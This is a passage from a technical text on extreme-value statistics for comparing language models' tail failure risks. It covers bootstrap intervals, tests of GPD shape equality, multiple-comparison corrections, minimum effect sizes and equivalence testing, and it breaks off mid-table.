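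### Why resampling does not reveal bias

The bootstrap does not reveal a bad threshold or a bad estimator, because the bias b appears in both lines of the calculation above and cancels when we subtract them. With a threshold of 3, the Hill estimate for model A settles near 0.26, although the true shape is 0. The resampled estimates also gather around 0.26, because every resample draws from the same scores and uses the same formula.

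Small samples cause another bias, which the bootstrap can partly measure but the percentile interval makes worse. Kyselý (2009), in *Coverage probability of bootstrap confidence intervals in heavy-tailed frequency models*, simulated samples of 20 excesses from a GPD with ξ = 0.2, and the probability-weighted-moment estimates averaged 0.144. If an evaluator gets this estimate and draws bootstrap samples from a GPD with ξ = 0.144, the new estimates will average about 0.10, by interpolation in Kyselý's results. The percentile interval then lies around 0.10, even further below the true value than the original estimate, whereas correcting the bias would move the interval up.

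Coles and Simiu's adjustment, which Caires tested, shifts all the resampled estimates so that their average equals the original estimate. In this example the average would move from 0.10 back to 0.144, which removes one of the two downward steps.

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap changes which percentiles of the resampled estimates form the interval. If 60% of the resampled estimates are below the original one, the bias correction alone replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with the 7.3rd and 99.3rd. A further adjustment allows for a standard error that changes with ξ.

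### Parametric resampling

In a parametric bootstrap, the evaluator fits a GPD to the k excesses, simulates many new sets of k excesses from the fitted GPD, and estimates ξ from each. The simulated sets can contain values larger than any observed. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) recommends the parametric bootstrap over standard errors and likelihood-based intervals when exceedances are few, because the usual justification for the other two relies on large samples.

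A parametric bootstrap is reliable only if the fitted GPD is roughly right. Simulating the two models separately ignores any prompts they share, which usually makes the interval for the difference somewhat too wide. Treating several outputs from the same prompt as independent makes the interval too narrow.

Another version, the test-inversion bootstrap, suits small samples better. As in the fixed-k method, the evaluator tests candidate values of ξ against simulated samples, but keeps a value if the observed estimate falls between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the simulated estimates. If the excesses follow a GPD exactly, the coverage is 95% even with k = 20, apart from simulation noise. In Kyselý's example, an observed 0.144 is a typical result for a true shape of 0.2, so the interval correctly moves up. For a difference between two models, the coverage is only approximate because the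 distribution of the estimated difference depends on both shapes.

*Bootstrap methods for statistical inference. Part ii* (Gilleland, 2020) discusses how hard it is to find accurate bootstrap methods for extremes. Gilleland's software offers m-out-of-n, parametric and test-inversion bootstraps.

### Coverage in simulations

Kyselý ran the most useful comparison for heavy tails. For each setting he drew 5,000 samples from a GPD, fitted a GPD to each by probability-weighted moments, and built percentile intervals from 1,000 resamples. The intervals were for the level that one excess in 100 passes, not for ξ. With a threshold at the 95th percentile, one output in 2,000 passes that level. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true level. "Redrawn" means ordinary resampling of the excesses.

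| True ξ | k | Redrawn | Parametric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | 78% | 88% |
| 0.1 | 40 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 90% | 92% |
| 0.2 | 20 | 73% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 40 | 81% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 100 | 87% | 92% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 63% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 40 | 71% | 86% |
| 0.4 | 100 | 82% | 90% |

Both methods give coverage below the nominal level in every row, and the shortfall is largest for the heaviest tails, which a safety evaluator most wants to detect. The parametric version does better in every row, but here the fitted family was the correct one. If the family is wrong, the ordinary bootstrap can do better once there is enough data. Kyselý also fitted a related but wrong distribution to light-to-moderate tails, and coverage of the parametric intervals fell from 78% with 20 observations to 73% with 100, while that of the ordinary ones rose from 72% to 78%.

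Ordinary resampling can be unstable when one value is far larger than the rest, as in Kyselý's rainfall data. At one Czech station, the largest daily rainfall in 45 years was 163 mm and the second largest was 83 mm. Some resamples left out the 163 mm storm and others included it several times, so the interval at that station was far wider than at similar ones.

Caires's simulations used a mildly bounded tail, with ξ = −0.13, and a much more distant target, the wave height expected once in 10,000 years. With maximum likelihood, nominal 95% percentile intervals covered the true value 80% of the time for 50 excesses, 84% for 100 and 89% for 250. Almost all the intervals that missed ended too low. The Coles and Simiu adjustment raised coverage by up to six percentage points, and without it the parametric bootstrap did worse than ordinary resampling. Switching to probability-weighted moments helped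 much more, raising the coverage of the ordinary percentile intervals to between 92% and 95%.

Kyselý used the same estimator and got much worse results from ordinary resampling, probably because his tails were heavy and this tail was not. An evaluator who does not know the sign of ξ should plan for a heavy tail.

Tajvidi (2004), in *Confidence intervals and accuracy estimation for heavy-tailed generalized Pareto distributions*, compared intervals for extreme quantiles and for the GPD parameters, including ξ. It also found no bootstrap method satisfactory in small samples. The comparison included BCa intervals, which Kyselý describes as usually better than percentile intervals but still too short. Results were more favourable in *A Pareto tail plot without moment restrictions* (2023), which tested intervals for a related tail statistic, including one that used a bootstrap variance, on exact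 Pareto data. All the intervals covered the true value too rarely with 20 effective observations but worked very well from about 80.

Arawjo, whose software package *evalstats* chooses statistical methods for small evaluations, strongly advises against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. This is the warning that evaluators of language models are most likely to meet. Arawjo simulated pass/fail results, scores between 0 and 1, and five-point ratings, and also drew small subsets from real benchmark results. Bootstrap intervals were overconfident in nearly every case. For paired pass/fail data, no version of the bootstrap reached its stated coverage, even with 100 items. On the other two data types, only the smooth bootstrap, which adds a little random noise to the redrawn scores, avoided overconfidence, but its intervals became too wide as the samples grew.

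These simulations concern average scores, not ξ, so the cut-off of 100 does not transfer directly. But an average is easier to bootstrap than a shape estimate because it depends much less on the largest few scores. The shape therefore probably needs at least as many exceedances as an average needs items.

### Which version to use

With k = 20, or 400 prompts at the 95th percentile, a percentile bootstrap of either kind is a poor choice. For a single model, the test-inversion bootstrap, a likelihood-ratio interval or a fixed-k interval is better, though the interval will be very wide with any of them. For a difference between models, a parametric bootstrap can give a rough idea of the uncertainty but probably understates it.

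With k = 100 (2,000 prompts), the parametric bootstrap with probability-weighted moments is reasonable if the GPD fits well. Kyselý's results suggest that nominal 95% intervals have about 90% to 92% coverage, at least for extreme quantiles. Test inversion is still better for a single shape. For a comparison on shared prompts, the evaluator can also redraw the prompts jointly and report the wider of the two intervals. If each prompt has several outputs, redrawing whole prompts is essential, and the number of distinct prompts in the tail is a better guide to the sample size than k.

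With k = 1,000 exceedances from 20,000 prompts, ordinary resampling of whole prompts is the best default. It keeps the models paired, does not require simulating data from a fitted GPD, and matches the setting in which de Haan and Zhou found good agreement. However, the exceedances have to come from the tail. An evaluator with 2,000 prompts could also reach k = 1,000 by counting the worse half of all outputs, but the bootstrap would then give a narrow interval around a shape that mostly describes ordinary outputs.

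## How should the tails of two models be tested against each other?

An evaluator with shape estimates for two models still has to decide whether the difference between the estimates could be noise. Several tests can help, but some are also sensitive to differences in scale, which an evaluator can easily mistake for differences in shape.

### The null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that ξ is the same for both models. Their scales and exceedance rates may take any values.

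A model can therefore be much worse than another even when the null hypothesis is true. Model B from the earlier toy pair has ξ = 0.25, σ = 0.75 and 5% of its outputs above the threshold u. Suppose model C also has ξ = 0.25, but σ = 1.5 and 10% of its outputs above u. One in 51 of model C's outputs exceeds u + 3, compared with one in 320 of model B's. At u + 10, model C's failures are 14 times as frequent as model B's. This ratio approaches 32 further into the tail, whereas the ratio between models B and A, whose shapes differ, grows without limit.

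Daouia, Padoan and Stupfler (2021), in *Optimal pooling and distributed inference for the tail index and extreme quantiles*, express equality of tail shapes in terms of quantiles. Under mild conditions, two heavy tails have the same shape exactly when the ratio of their extreme quantiles converges to a finite positive number. For models C and B that number is about 2.4. A test of equal shapes therefore checks whether one far tail is roughly a stretched copy of the other.

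### The z-test and the likelihood-ratio test

The simplest test divides the difference between the two estimates by its standard error:

z = (ξ̂_A − ξ̂_B) / √(SE_A² + SE_B²),

where the hats mark estimates. If the samples are independent, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. For maximum likelihood, each standard error is about (1 + ξ̂)/√k. For Hill estimates H_A and H_B with the same k, Leimenstoll and Schienle (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Causal Effects in Extremes Under General Conditions*, use

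z = √k × (H_A − H_B) / √(H_A² + H_B²).

Like the Wald interval, this test relies on standard errors that depend on the estimates themselves. The likelihood-ratio test avoids them:

1. Fit a GPD to each model's excesses separately, and add the two maximized log-likelihoods.
2. Fit both sets again with a single shared ξ but separate scales. For each candidate ξ, find the best σ for each model, add the two log-likelihoods, and keep the ξ with the highest total.
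3. Double the drop in log-likelihood from step 1 to step 2. In large samples, if the shapes are equal, the result exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time.

With few exceedances, the cut-off of 3.84 is only approximate. The evaluator can replace it by simulating many pairs of samples from the shared-ξ fit in step 2, running the whole procedure on each pair, and taking the 95th percentile of the resulting test statistics.

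### The F-test on Hill estimates

If both tails are exactly Pareto, the evaluator can test whether their shapes are equal without a large-sample approximation. For scores above the threshold u, log(score/u) has an exponential distribution with mean ξ, and the Hill estimate H is the average of k such values. When two independent models have equal shapes, the ratio H_A/H_B follows an F distribution with 2k_A and 2k_B degrees of freedom. The shared ξ cancels in the ratio, so the evaluator doesn't need to know it.

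The same Pareto setting allows an exact check on the other two tests. When both models have k exceedances, the likelihood-ratio statistic simplifies to 2k × log[(H_A + H_B)²/(4H_A H_B)]. Each test then finds a significant difference when the ratio of the larger Hill estimate to the smaller exceeds a threshold. The table gives this threshold for each test at the nominal 5% level, with the true false-positive rate in brackets.

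| k per model | z-test | Likelihood-ratio test | F-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.97 (3.5%) | 1.87 (5.1%) | 1.88 (5%) |
| 50 | 1.50 (4.4%) | 1.48 (5.1%) | 1.48 (5%) |
| 100 | 1.33 (4.7%) | 1.32 (5.0%) | 1.32 (5%) |

With 20 exceedances per model, one model's tail estimate has to be almost double the other's for the difference to be statistically significant. The z-test is a little too conservative, but the choice among the three tests makes little difference at this sample size.

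The Pareto assumption matters far more. Above a threshold of 3, models A and B have nearly equal Hill estimates despite their different shapes, so the F-test would almost never detect the difference. The test can also reject equality when the shapes are the same. Two exponential tails above u = 3, with scales of 1 and 2, both have shape 0, but their Hill estimates converge to about 0.26 and 0.45. With 50 exceedances per model, the F-test would reject equality in roughly three evaluations out of four, entirely because the scales differ.

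Leimenstoll and Schienle try to avoid this problem by adding a constant to each variable so that the shifted data look Pareto, and they check the result with a quantile plot. For a GPD with positive ξ, the right shift makes the threshold equal to σ/ξ, which is 3 for model B. But σ/ξ depends on the unknown shape, so an evaluator who chooses the shift from the data is in effect estimating a second parameter without counting its uncertainty, and the F distribution no longer applies exactly. No finite shift makes an exponential tail like model A's Pareto.

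Most published tests in this area apply only to heavy tails, because they use Hill estimates or log ratios. For scores that may have an exponential or bounded tail, the GPD versions of the z-test and the likelihood-ratio test are safer.

### What a permutation test compares

A permutation test appears to need no assumptions about the tail. The evaluator pools both models' excesses, shuffles the model labels many times, and recalculates the difference between the groups after each shuffle. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed difference.

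Shuffling excesses between the two models is justified only if, under the null hypothesis, both sets of excesses have the same distribution, including the same scale. A plain permutation test therefore tests whether the entire tail above the threshold is the same for both models.

Suppose two models have exponential tails, and each of the second model's scores is half the first's. With 50 excesses per model above its own 95th percentile, the average excesses are about 1 and 0.5. A permutation test on the difference between these averages would reject equality more than 80% of the time, although both tails have a shape parameter of 0.

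Using the difference in estimated ξ as the test statistic helps, because multiplying all of one model's excesses by a constant does not change its estimate. But the shuffled groups still mix excesses of two different scales. Such a mixture tends to look heavier-tailed than either model, so the shuffled differences reflect a population that matches neither. This probably makes the test too cautious in most cases, but the 5% false-positive rate is not guaranteed.

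Removing the scale before shuffling is better. If both models have the same ξ, and it is below 1, dividing each model's excesses by their average gives the two models the same population distribution. The test is then approximately valid in large samples, but not exact, because the averages are estimated from the same data.

Yang (2026), in *Testing Tail-Index Homogeneity via Exceedance—Covariate Independence*, does something similar for heavy tails by dividing each score by its group's threshold and taking the logarithm. If the tails are Pareto with equal shapes, these log ratios have the same distribution in every group, whatever the scales and exceedance rates. Yang proves that shuffling them gives the right error rate in large samples, provided the thresholds are high enough for departures from Pareto to be negligible.

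### Why overlapping intervals are a poor test

Many readers compare two models by checking whether their 95% confidence intervals overlap, which is stricter than testing the difference at the 5% level. The intervals are separate only when the estimates differ by more than 1.96 × (SE_A + SE_B), or 3.92s if both standard errors equal s. The standard error of the difference is then √2 × s, so the overlap rule requires z above 2.77 (p = 0.006), whereas a 5% test requires z above 1.96.

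If two intervals do not overlap, the difference is significant by a wide margin, assuming the intervals are sound. If they overlap, the difference may or may not be significant. For example, if two estimates, each from 50 exceedances, are 0 and 0.6, their intervals run from −0.28 to 0.28 and from 0.16 to 1.04. These overlap, yet z is 2.25 and p is 0.025.

This strictness lowers the power in small evaluations, from about 20% to about 5% when models A and B have 50 exceedances each.

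If the standard errors are about equal and the samples are independent, checking whether 83% intervals overlap corresponds to a 5% test. When the models share prompts, requiring 95% intervals not to overlap is usually an even stricter test than it is for independent samples. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, it requires z above 3.92, or p below 0.0001.

### Models that answer the same prompts

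The z-test, likelihood-ratio test and F-test described above assume independent samples. Two models that answer the same prompts often fail badly on some of the same ones, which makes their shape estimates positively correlated and reduces the sampling error of the difference between them.

For Pareto tails, the size of this effect has a simple form. Let E be log(score/u) divided by ξ, which has an exponential distribution with mean 1. The error in model A's Hill estimate is about

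H_A − ξ_A ≈ (ξ_A/k) × [sum of (E − 1) over model A's exceedances],

and the same holds for model B. To get the covariance, multiply the two errors and take the average. Products from different prompts average to zero, because the prompts are independent. A prompt on which only one model passes its threshold appears in only one of the sums. What remains are the s prompts on which both models pass:

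Cov(H_A, H_B) ≈ ξ_A ξ_B × s × c / k²,

where c is the average of (E_A − 1)(E_B − 1) on the shared prompts.

One might expect c to depend on how closely the two models' scores agree on those prompts. However, a theorem by Daouia and colleagues gives the covariance in terms of the tail overlap alone, which implies that c is 1 in large samples as long as the overlap persists at higher thresholds. Since each Hill estimate has variance ξ²/k, the correlation between the two estimates is simply s/k, the share of extreme prompts that the models have in common. (With unequal numbers of exceedances, it is s/√(k_A k_B).)

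The variance of the difference is then about

(H_A² + H_B² − 2(s/k)H_A H_B) / k.

Suppose two models each have 50 exceedances, 25 of them on the same prompts, and Hill estimates of 0.29 and 0.21. Treating the samples as independent gives z = 1.58 and p = 0.11, while including the covariance gives z = 2.18 and p = 0.03. When the true shapes are equal, this overlap halves the variance and so reduces the standard error by 29%, as doubling the number of independent exceedances would. The earlier example with the same overlap assumed that c was 0.5 and found a reduction of only 13%.

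Pairing gains less if the overlap shrinks at higher thresholds. At the 95th percentile, two unrelated models would share about 2.5 of their 50 extreme prompts by chance, although their estimates would be uncorrelated. In such cases c is below 1, so s/k overstates the correlation and the test rejects too often. The evaluator can check for this by raising the threshold. If the models share 25 of their top 50 prompts but only 5 of their top 25, the formula probably overstates the gain from pairing.

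Ignoring positive dependence makes a test of a difference too cautious, but it makes confidence intervals for a pooled estimate of a common shape too narrow, because positively correlated errors do not average out as independent errors do. In simulations by Daouia and colleagues with 1,000 observations in total, nominal 95% intervals that ignored strong dependence covered the common shape as little as 75% of the time.

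Hu and Hou (2024), in *Bootstrap-based Inference for Bivariate Heteroscedastic Extremes with a Changing Tail Copula*, use a bootstrap instead of the covariance formula. They draw a random weight with mean 1 and variance 1 for each pair of observations, apply it to both members, recompute both Hill estimates, and repeat this many times. The spread of the reweighted differences then includes the dependence within pairs. Their theory also allows extreme values to become more or less common through the data set, as they might if prompts are in order of difficulty. They prove that the test's false-positive rate approaches the chosen level as the numbers of observations and reweightings grow.

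Leimenstoll and Schienle mainly use a 2018 test by Hoga that needs no variance estimate. It calculates the difference between the Hill estimates on the first 20% of the observations, then on steadily larger portions up to the full data set. The test statistic divides the squared final difference by a measure of how much the running difference fluctuated, and a value above 55.44 is significant at the 5% level. The result depends on the order of the observations, which is sensible for a time series, but prompts are often in arbitrary order and shuffling them would change the result.

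For GPD estimates, the correlation has no equally simple formula. When there are enough exceedances, the practical way to account for it is a bootstrap that resamples whole prompts. A permutation test on shared prompts has to swap the two models' rescaled scores within each prompt, because shuffling scores across prompts would destroy the pairing. Yang's theory does not cover this case because it assumes independent observations.

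### Several models at once

A leaderboard with eight models has 28 pairs. If all eight had the same tail shape, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 1.4 false positives on average.

An omnibus test asks a single question, whether all the shapes are equal. Daouia and colleagues compare each model's Hill estimate H_j with a pooled estimate H, which weights each model by k_j/H_j² when the samples are independent. The statistic is

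Λ = sum over models of k_j (H_j − H)² / H_j².

If m models have equal shapes, Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. A more general version uses the overlaps between models' extreme prompts to allow for dependence.

Suppose five independent models have 50 exceedances each and Hill estimates of 0.20, 0.22, 0.25, 0.28 and 0.35. The pooled estimate is 0.24 and Λ is 8.4, which gives p = 0.08. If an evaluator compared only the two most extreme models, the ratio would be 1.75 and the F-test would give a p-value of about 0.006. That p-value overstates the evidence because it ignores that the pair was selected from ten possible pairs for having the largest difference.

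Omnibus tests of this kind, known as Wald tests, become unreliable when there are many models. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *High-dimensional inference for extreme value indices*, simulated a Wald test on 50 variables with 2,000 observations and 90 exceedances each. At a nominal level of 5%, it rejected a true null hypothesis between 11% and 36% of the time, depending on the distribution. With 150 variables, the error rate was as high as 97%. The test has to invert an estimated matrix of all the pairwise overlaps, which was sometimes impossible under strong dependence.

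Chen and Zhou instead look only at the model that is furthest from the average. With the same k for every model, and H̄ as the plain average of the estimates, their statistic is the largest value of √k × |H_j/H̄ − 1|. They offer two ways to set the cut-off:

- A formula based on the Gumbel distribution, the usual limit for the maximum of many normal errors. It assumes that most pairs of variables have little tail dependence. For 50 variables the 5% cut-off is 3.36, close to the 3.29 that comes from simply dividing the 5% among 50 two-sided tests.
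- A bootstrap that gives each observation a random normal multiplier, shared by all the variables. It allows strong dependence, so it is the better choice for models that answer the same prompts.

In the simulations with 50 variables and 90 exceedances, the Gumbel version had false-positive rates of 1% to 6%, and the bootstrap version 3% to 6%. When three of the 50 shapes were 42% too high or too low, the bootstrap version detected a departure at least 93% of the time. With one such shape, it did so 60% to 94% of the time. These simulations tested whether every shape equalled a value stated in advance. A comparison of models has to use the average shape instead, which makes no difference in the limit of many variables but could matter with only five or ten.

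The choice of test can change the conclusion on real data. For wind gusts at 35 Dutch weather stations, the Wald test rejected equal shapes at the 5% level. The Gumbel version never rejected them, and the bootstrap version did not for most choices of k. Chen and Zhou saw no apparent differences among the individual estimates.

Yang's permutation test checks more broadly whether the tail's shape varies with any recorded property of an output, such as the model that produced it or the length or topic of the prompt. It keeps the k largest scores and measures how far apart each pair is in log ratio and in that property. Distance covariance summarizes whether these two distances rise and fall together. Its population value is zero only if the log ratios and the property are independent. The evaluator then shuffles the log ratios and checks whether the original value is unusually large compared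 with the shuffled values.

Most of the scores that pass a single high threshold come from the heaviest-tailed group, leaving few scores from other groups for comparison. Yang's adaptive version uses a fifth of the data to estimate which outputs have heavier tails, divides the rest into two groups on that basis, and keeps about the same number of top scores from each.

The smallest simulations had 2,000 observations and k = 50 across all groups. False-positive rates were 4% to 6% for both the adaptive and single-threshold versions of the test. In one design the true shape varied widely, from 0.34 to 0.98, but the adaptive version detected the difference only 53% of the time and the single-threshold version 34%. Two competing regression tests detected it 51% and 59% of the time. The random split also adds noise. On 24,944 French motor insurance claims, with k = 1,247, ten different splits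 gave p-values from 0.13 to 0.71. An evaluator who uses this test should fix the splits in advance to avoid choosing the most convenient one.

A significant omnibus test shows that the shapes are not all equal, but evaluators usually want to know which models differ, and that requires pairwise tests with a correction for multiple comparisons. The Bonferroni method divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests, so with 28 pairs each p-value has to be below 0.0018. Holm's method controls the same error rate and rejects at least as often. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/28, the next smallest with 0.05/27, and so on, stopping at the first that fails. Both methods remain valid when the tests are dependent, as they are here because each model appears in seven pairs. Testing each pair at several thresholds adds comparisons that the correction must also count.

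With 50 exceedances per model, the Bonferroni correction for the 28 pairs among eight models raises the ratio of Hill estimates needed for significance in the F-test from 1.48 to about 1.88. A single comparison with 20 exceedances per model requires the same ratio. If the evaluator names one baseline model in advance and compares the other seven only with it, the required ratio falls to about 1.72.

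## How large must a difference in shape be to matter?

A test can show that two models' shape parameters probably differ, but not whether the difference is large enough to affect a decision. To judge that, an evaluator has to work out how many additional serious failures the difference would lead to, or how much worse the rarest outputs would be.

### From shape to failure rates

Suppose 5% of outputs from each of three models score above the same threshold u. The baseline model has an exponential tail (ξ = 0) with a scale of σ = 1. The heavier-tailed model has the same scale but ξ = 0.1, and the larger-scale model has an exponential tail with σ = 1.15. The GPD formula gives the chance that an output above u exceeds it by more than y. The last two columns show the ratio of this chance to the baseline's for the other two models.

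| Excess y | Baseline | ξ = 0.1 | σ = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | × 1.05 | × 1.14 |
| 3 | 5.0% | × 1.46 | × 1.48 |
| 5 | 0.67% | × 2.6 | × 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.0045% | × 21.5 | × 3.7 |
| 15 | 0.00003% | × 343 | × 7.1 |

A shape difference of 0.1 raises the failure rate by about half at y = 3, which many evaluators would tolerate, but more than twentyfold at y = 10.

The same comparison in quantiles shows how bad an output of a given rarity is. The entries are amounts above u.

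| Score exceeded by one output in | Baseline | ξ = 0.1 | σ = 1.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| 10,000 | 6.2 | 8.6 | 7.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.8 | 19.5 | 12.4 |

Huang, Stein and colleagues (2015), in *Estimating changes in temperature extremes from millennial scale climate simulations*, describe the same pattern for yearly temperature extremes. Moderate changes in ξ hardly affect levels that a yearly extreme passes more often than once in ten years, but strongly affect much rarer levels.

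### Confusing shape with scale

Near the threshold, the heavier-tailed and larger-scale models are almost impossible to tell apart. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the expected number of outputs above u + 3 is 3.6 for one and 3.7 for the other.

An approximation shows why the match occurs around y = 3. Starting from an exponential tail, a small increase d in the shape multiplies the chance of passing y by roughly exp(d(y/σ)²/2). Increasing the scale by a small fraction s multiplies it by roughly exp(s × y/σ). The two effects are equal when s = d × y/(2σ), which is 0.15 for d = 0.1 and y/σ = 3. Further out, the shape effect is larger because its exponent grows with the square of y, while the exponent for scale grows only in proportion to y.

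Estimation error makes differences in shape and scale harder to tell apart. In large samples from an exponential tail, the maximum likelihood estimates of ξ and σ have a correlation of about −0.7, so when the estimate of ξ is too high, the estimate of σ is usually too low. With 50 exceedances, the standard error of σ is about 20%, so a real 15% difference in scale would usually go undetected. Opposite errors in ξ and σ partly cancel in a quantile that is not too extreme. In the Padua rainfall data, Belzile and Davison found that the estimated shape varied considerably with the threshold while the estimated 100-year rainfall stayed roughly constant. They add that the goal in most applications is to estimate a quantity such as a high quantile, rather than ξ and σ themselves.

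Some published comparisons describe a difference in scale as one in shape. *ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) rates the factual errors of 21 open-weight language models from 0 to 4 and compares their "tail shape" using the slope b from the law relating earthquake frequency to magnitude. Apart from a correction for rounded scores, b is 0.434 divided by the average excess over a cut-off. For an exponential tail the average excess is σ, so a difference in b is a difference in scale. DeepSeek-V3.2 has b = 0.655 and Ministral-14B has b = 1.122 at the same error rate, which in GPD terms correspond to exponential tails with scales of about 0.66 and 0.39. That difference could be important, but it is not evidence about ξ. Models A and B from the earlier toy pair have shapes of 0 and 0.25 but the same average excess, so they would have the same b.

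An evaluator who reports a difference in ξ should therefore also report both models' scales, σ, and compare their high quantiles. The scales must refer to the same threshold, because σ changes with the threshold unless ξ is zero.

### Choosing a minimum effect size

The minimum effect size should come from the consequences of failure. One way to derive it is:

1. Choose the score x above which an output counts as a serious failure.
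2. Estimate the number of outputs N that the deployed model will produce in a day, and decide how many serious failures a day are tolerable.
3. Take the baseline's exceedance rate and scale, and find the ξ at which N × P(score > u) × P(excess > x − u) reaches the tolerable number.
4. Subtract the baseline's ξ. The result is the minimum effect size.

Step 1 can determine the result of the comparison. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), which also multiplies query volume by failure probability, found that GPT-OSS produced gibberish in about 6% of outputs. Gemma produced almost no gibberish but failed to refuse in about 14% of outputs, much more often than GPT-OSS. Which model fails more depends on which of these behaviours counts as a failure.

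For step 2, *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) proposes a "failure budget", a maximum weighted number of failures per 1,000 requests, set by the risk class of each use. A system that makes credit decisions and an internal search assistant should have different budgets even if they run on the same model. Such a budget is an average, so the number of failures can vary from day to day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, or one harmful output a day on average. About 37% of days would have none, and some would have several.

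Suppose a company runs the baseline model at a million outputs a day, treats scores above u + 10 as serious failures, and can tolerate ten of them a day. The baseline produces 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.0000454, or about 2.3 a day. Ten a day would be one exceedance in 5,000, so the company has to solve

(1 + 10ξ)^(−1/ξ) = 1/5,000,

which gives ξ ≈ 0.037. A replacement model with the same exceedance rate and scale would exceed the budget if its shape were more than 0.037 above the baseline's. With ξ = 0.1 it would produce about 49 serious failures a day.

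The limit of 0.037 assumes that the scale stays the same. If the replacement also had σ = 1.15, it would produce 8.4 serious failures a day even with an exponential tail, and the largest tolerable ξ would fall to about 0.005. This company would do better to set its limit on the rate of failures above u + 10, and to use 0.037 as a guide to how precisely the evaluation must measure the shape.

A larger difference is acceptable in a smaller deployment. With 10,000 outputs a day, serious failures starting at u + 5, and the same tolerance of ten a day, the minimum effect size is about 0.12.

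Both calculations assume that the evaluation prompts resemble real use and that the GPD holds as far out as x, which a small test cannot confirm. Huang and colleagues could check how large extrapolation errors get because they had 1,000 simulated years for each climate. At one location in Idaho, the 100-year cold extreme warmed by 8.4 °C between the two climates. Estimates of that change from 20-year segments could be off by 10 °C in either direction.

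### The 0.10 floor

Zhou proposes a fixed rule that evaluators of language models should claim a difference in tail shape only if the 95% confidence intervals for the two shapes don't overlap and the estimated difference is more than 0.10. Zhou treats 0.10 as the smallest difference worth publishing and plans the sample size around it.

The floor is useful because the evaluator fixes it in advance and because it keeps trivial differences from counting as findings when the sample is huge. Zhou simulated pairs of samples with 200 to 3,000 exceedances each. When the true difference was zero, at most 4% of pairs passed both criteria, and when it was 0.05, fewer than 10% did. Zhou set ξ = 0 for one model and σ = 1 for both in every simulation, so the results do not show how the rule performs for heavier tails or unequal scales.

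The floor adds very little at Zhou's planned sample size. With 1,500 exceedances per model and shapes near zero, two 95% intervals separate only when the estimates differ by about 0.10 anyway. The floor matters in much larger samples, because with 20,000 exceedances per model the intervals could separate at a difference of 0.03.

Passing the rule also doesn't show that the true difference is larger than 0.10. With 1,500 exceedances per model, shape estimates of 0 and 0.12 would pass, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.04 to 0.20. The rule has the same form as the hybrid of p-value and effect size discussed in *A Proposed Hybrid Effect Size Plus p-Value Criterion* (2021). That comment contrasts it with testing a "thick null", the hypothesis that the true effect is too small to matter.

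The larger problem is that a difference of 0.10 in ξ corresponds to very different amounts of harm in different evaluations. For a baseline with ξ = 0 and σ = 1, failures above u + 3 double when ξ rises by about 0.22. Failures above u + 5 double with a rise of 0.07, and those above u + 10 with a rise of 0.015. If σ were 2, u + 10 would be only five scale units above u, and doubling the failures beyond it would again take a rise of 0.07.

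The effect of a given difference in ξ also depends on the starting value. With σ = 1, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.6 increases the chance of passing u + 10 by about 40%, while raising it from 0 to 0.1 increases that chance more than twentyfold. Raising ξ from −0.1 to 0 takes passing u + 10 from impossible to once in 22,000 exceedances. A floor of 0.10 is a reasonable convention for deciding what to publish when nobody has a particular deployment in mind, but as a safety criterion it could be far too lenient or needlessly strict.

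### Showing that two models match

Sometimes the evaluator wants to show that a difference is small. For example, the claim that tail shape adds information beyond the average and the tail magnitude requires two models that match on both. A non-significant difference is not enough to show that they match, because in a small sample it may only reflect low power, as Zhou points out.

Suppose two models have exponential tails with σ = 1, and the evaluator treats a difference of less than 0.25 in tail magnitude over the worst tenth as negligible. With 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error of the difference is about 0.19. An observed difference of 0.2 then has a p-value of about 0.3, but the true difference could easily be 0.4.

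An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the claim that the models match. The standard version is the two one-sided tests procedure (TOST), which Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends to psychologists. For an estimated difference d with standard error SE and a tolerance δ, the evaluator calculates

z₁ = (d + δ)/SE and z₂ = (d − δ)/SE.

The evaluator rejects differences of −δ or lower at the 5% level if z₁ is above 1.645, and differences of δ or higher if z₂ is below −1.645. The evaluator declares equivalence only if both are rejected, which is the same as the whole 90% confidence interval lying between −δ and δ.

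In the example, z₁ is 2.3 but z₂ is only −0.26, so the evaluator cannot claim a match. With 20,000 prompts per model and an observed difference of 0.1, the standard error would be 0.044. The difference would be statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the 90% interval of 0.03 to 0.17 would be well within the tolerance, so the models would still match for practical purposes.

Zhou's protocol fixes tolerances in advance and applies this kind of test to the average score and the tail magnitude before it compares shapes. It uses 95% intervals, which makes a match harder to establish.

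### Larger than matters, smaller than matters, or undecided

*Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance* (Isager and Fitzgerald, 2024) combines equivalence testing with tests for a difference larger than the minimum effect that matters. If the 95% interval lies entirely beyond the minimum effect in either direction, the evaluator can conclude that the difference is large enough to matter. If the 90% interval lies entirely between the minimum effects in the two directions, the evaluator can conclude that the difference is too small to matter. Otherwise the result is undecided. The first interval is wider because the evaluator could wrongly declare either model to have the heavier tail, and the 5% error rate is split equally between those two errors.

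An evaluator who prefers to report one interval can use the 95% interval for all three verdicts, though this somewhat reduces the power to establish equivalence. The table shows these verdicts for a minimum effect of 0.10 in ξ, along with the result of an ordinary test against zero.

| Estimated difference in ξ | 95% interval | Test against zero | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.19 to 0.69 | Not significant | Undecided |
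| 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 | Significant | Larger than matters |
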